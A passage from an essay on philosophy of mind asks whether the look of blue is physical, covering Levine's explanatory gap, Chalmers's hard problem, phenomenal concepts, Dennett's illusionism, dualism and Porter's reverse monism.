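Levine did not conclude that blue is non-physical, because R may be what seeing red is, even if nobody can understand why. He also considered the reply that all explanation stops somewhere. For example, physicists do not derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, and few people feel that this leaves something out. He accepted this for gravity, but thought it odd for an unexplained fact of this kind to appear only in something as large and complicated as a brain.

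He drew a further consequence by imagining aliens who behave as people in pain do but have hydraulic nervous systems, with "D-valves" that open where human C-fibres would fire. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens have none. It might equally be the firing of C-fibres *or* the opening of D-valves. Both hypotheses fit the evidence from humans equally well, and the aliens' behaviour can't settle the matter, because the question is whether pain lies behind it. So even if someone correctly identified pain with a physical state, this would be of little use as a definition, since nobody could know how widely to apply it.

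David Chalmers coined the phrase "hard problem" in the mid-1990s for a much older difficulty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*. The problem is why experience accompanies any of the brain's activity. He contrasted it with questions about what the brain does, such as how it sorts wavelengths and how a driver comes to stop at a red light. Those questions are difficult, but researchers know what sort of answer they want. Chalmers argues that someone who knew everything about the molecules in a kettle could work out that the water was boiling, but nobody could work out from facts about neurons that a person was seeing blue. He concludes from this gap that the experience is a further fact about the world.

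*Function and Phenomenology* traces the problem to the word "accompanies". If experience just is a certain kind of brain activity, it doesn't accompany that activity, and there is nothing to explain. This is a fair criticism of how Chalmers puts the question, but it doesn't remove Levine's difficulty in seeing why that activity should be the experience of blue rather than another colour.

### A gap between concepts

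The most popular way to accept the gap and still hold that blue is physical is to say that the gap lies between two ways of thinking. Chalmers's paper *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* calls this the phenomenal concept strategy, following the philosopher Daniel Stoljar. Two of its main defenders are Loar and Papineau, whose accounts of phenomenal concepts might have helped the diarist.

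A person with a phenomenal concept of blue recognises or remembers its look without describing it. Because the concept contains no description, no one could get from it to facts about neurons, or from those facts to it, by reasoning alone. So, as *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* points out, however much she learns about the brain, she can always think that all of it might be true and this look might still be missing. On this view, she can think this because of how her concepts work, so it is not evidence about whether the look is physical.

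Papineau has also compared such concepts to quotation, in which a phrase like *the word "blue"* refers to a word by containing it. *Phenomenal Concepts Strategy and Chalmers' Argument* lists him and Block as defenders of this "quotational" account, on which a thought about an experience contains that experience or a faint copy of it. If so, thinking about the look of blue is a little like seeing blue, while thinking about neurons is not. It wouldn't follow that the neurons themselves leave out the look, since a thought can lack a property that its object has, but that mistake would be easy to make.

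Other versions compare the look of blue to "here". A walker with a perfect map of a moor may still be lost. When she learns where she is, she doesn't discover a place missing from the map. The comparison shows how someone can know all the facts of one kind and still lack a piece of knowledge, but "here" has no character of its own, and blue does. The map can show why a particular spot is "here" for the walker, but nothing comparable shows why a particular pattern of neural firing is *this* look.

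Chalmers objects to every version of the strategy by asking whether a zombie would have the feature of human minds that the version relies on. If we can conceive of a zombie without the feature, then physical facts don't explain the feature, and there is still a gap, now between the physical facts and the feature. If a zombie would have to have the feature, then the feature can't explain our situation, because a zombie would have it and still not know how blue looks.

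Murillo-Lara answers that the second half of this objection misunderstands why zombies aren't in our situation, which is that they lack a kind of mental state we have. If sharing our situation requires having all of our mental states, no zombie could share it, whatever concepts it had, so comparing zombies with us doesn't test what the concepts explain. Papineau accepts the dilemma. A physicalist can do this fairly comfortably, because she already expects a gap wherever someone describes a thing first in terms of experience and then in terms of the brain, including when that thing is a phenomenal concept.

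That makes the position consistent, but it also leaves some people unsatisfied. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine thinks the close relation between a phenomenal concept and its experience itself needs a physical explanation. The strategy works best as an account of definition. It predicts that nobody can define blue for a person who has never seen it, and explains why this would be so even if seeing blue were as physical as digestion.

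### Nothing is blue

Porter thought that few people would "do a Dennett" and deny that anything is really blue. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett argues with an imaginary opponent called Otto, who insists that he is aware of a private shade of pink. Dennett replies that there is no such shade, and that Otto is mistaking a complex set of dispositions to react to pink things for an inner colour. A commenter objected that Dennett doesn't deny colour, only that it has the private and indescribable character philosophers have claimed for it. Porter thought the passage left no appearance of pink, only beliefs about one.

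Illusionists such as Frankish now put this more carefully, as a mistake people make about their own experiences. The Montreal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness* notes that Dennett compared the hard problem to vitalism, the old belief that living things need a special life force. Biologists never found the force, but they explained processes such as growth and reproduction, and people stopped asking about it.

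The best argument for illusionism concerns what makes people talk about blue. Porter typed "where's the blue?" because neurons sent signals to his muscles, and a complete physical account of those signals would explain every word. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a zombie whose brain passes colour to its speech system as a grid, in which each point carries a simple, irreducible impression of being the right colour. Asked about red, the zombie would describe something very like what people call the mysterious redness of red, and would also find red impossible to define. The post reaches no firm conclusion from this, but expresses doubt that the zombie would experience any redness.

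The argument seems to show that people would judge blue to be indefinable and mysterious whether or not it was physical, so their judgement is poor evidence that it is non-physical. But it doesn't follow that there is no blue. A complete physical account of why a woman says there is a tree outside her window includes the tree. Similarly, someone who identifies the look of blue with a state of the visual system can say that this state is part of the physical account of what Porter typed.

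Porter replied to Dennett that appearances are real. If a man hallucinates an apple, there is no apple, but there is an appearance of one. Porter allowed that people make mistakes about their own experience, but not mistakes as large as Dennett's argument requires. The French philosopher François Kammerer offers an explanation of why this reply is so convincing. As Brown and Papineau report it, he thinks that people understand minds through a built-in mechanism that makes it impossible for them to think they only seem to be having an experience. This would explain why illusionism is hard to believe even if it is true, but it gives no reason to think that it is true.

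Illusionists can define the blue they reject as something simple, private and indescribable, much as people can define "unicorn" without believing in unicorns. They then need another word for what happens when someone looks at the sky.

### Blue as a basic ingredient

Dualists take the gap at face value. They think physics leaves blue out because blue is an additional feature of the world, which basic laws connect to certain brain states. Levine has moved towards such a view, which he calls strong emergentism. Closer To Truth quotes him as saying in 2019 that he "strongly incline[s]" towards it. He thinks that how the brain works can explain why orange looks more like red than like blue, but that it may just be a law of nature that one state comes with redness and another with greenness. The link between brain states and colours would then be as basic as the strength of gravity, an idea he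 resisted in 1983.

The main difficulty is that blue then seems to do nothing. If physical causes fully explain the movements of Porter's fingers, the blue he was writing about had no influence on what he wrote, so it would be a remarkable coincidence that he described it correctly. Levine recognises the problem. A dualist can say that experiences do affect neurons, but then some neurons should fire without a sufficient physical cause, and neuroscientists have found none that do.

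Porter tried to avoid this by reversing the usual identification, a view he called reverse monism. He said that some of what physicists describe as particles is really blue, rather than that blue is really particles in motion. Like many panpsychists, he thought physics leaves open what matter is in itself. Blue would then have effects, because it would be one of the things whose behaviour physicists' equations describe.

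He illustrated this with a simplified model of sight, in which all a person sees at one moment is a disc with a shade of colour at every point. Three numbers, for hue, saturation and intensity, fix each shade, so a mathematician could write down the whole experience as a rule that assigns three numbers to each point of the disc. A physical theory might include something in the brain with exactly that description. A scientist could master the theory and predict all of that thing's behaviour without realising that it was someone's view of a garden. She could find out only by connecting the theory's terms with her own experiences.

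This is an attractive account of why definitions fail. If physics describes only how things behave, its terms can't define the inner nature of anything, and blue is unusual only because people are acquainted with it. But Porter admitted that the details were hard to work out. Colours occur as parts of whole experiences, so he needed a single physical thing with as much structure as a whole experience, and a collection of separate neurons didn't seem to him to qualify. He suggested a large quantum-entangled object, whose parts have no complete description of their own. He cited no evidence that the brain contains one, and said he would look for another theory if researchers searched and found nothing.

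### What indefinability is evidence of

Everyone in this dispute agrees that nobody can define blue for someone who has never seen a colour. Porter expects this because physics omits blue, Loar and Papineau because of how people think about their experiences, and Barta because the parts of the brain that produce speech receive only a label. Since all these theories predict the failure, it doesn't help us choose between them. It is good evidence that people have a way of thinking about blue that doesn't depend on description, but hardly any evidence about whether blue is physical.

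A man may recognise his sister's walk from across a car park without being able to describe it, and no one supposes that her walk is non-physical. But if someone films her and measures how her hips and knees move, he can see from the measurements why her walk is distinctive. None of the many measurements people have made of the brain explains blue in this way. Porter's side therefore gets its evidence from the failure to explain blue rather than the failure to describe it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much explanation we can reasonably expect. Brown and Papineau would say that no explanation is due, because identities, such as water being H₂O, don't need one. Levine would answer that water being H₂O explains a good deal, including why water is wet.

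### Blue and consciousness compared

One of Porter's longest exchanges was with a commenter called Dan, who thought the main problem was that "we can't imagine or describe lack-of-experience". Dan said that if aliens had no idea what people meant by conscious experience, nothing anyone told them would help. Dan also suspected that the belief in consciousness might be a glitch in human thinking, partly because nobody could define consciousness or say what its absence would be like.

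Porter replied with much the same contrast as Searle's, between being asleep and being awake, and saw at once that he would have to refine it to allow for dreams. He never had to do this for blue, because his readers could look at something blue and then at something red and know which quality he was asking about, even when they thought the question was silly.

The contrast also helps researchers, who can show a volunteer blue and then green, note which activity in her visual system changes, and ask her about both. They can't do the same with consciousness and its absence.

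Contrasts did not help Porter's readers explain why any pattern of neural firing should look blue. Suppose, impossibly, that a patient could observe her own unconsciousness under anaesthetic and remember it afterwards. She would then have as good a contrast for "conscious" as everybody has for "blue", and could use it to explain the word to anyone who had done the same. But she would be no closer to knowing why one state of her brain came with experience and the other did not.

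Explaining something does not always require having experienced its absence, either. Before the 1640s nobody had felt what it was like to be without air pressure, because everyone had lived under it from birth. Evangelista Torricelli inferred that it existed from a glass tube in which a column of mercury stood about 76 centimetres high with an empty space above it. He could see that the space contained no air without having been inside it. Researchers who compare patients with and without signs of consciousness also study an absence from the outside, but they cannot see it as Torricelli could see the empty space.
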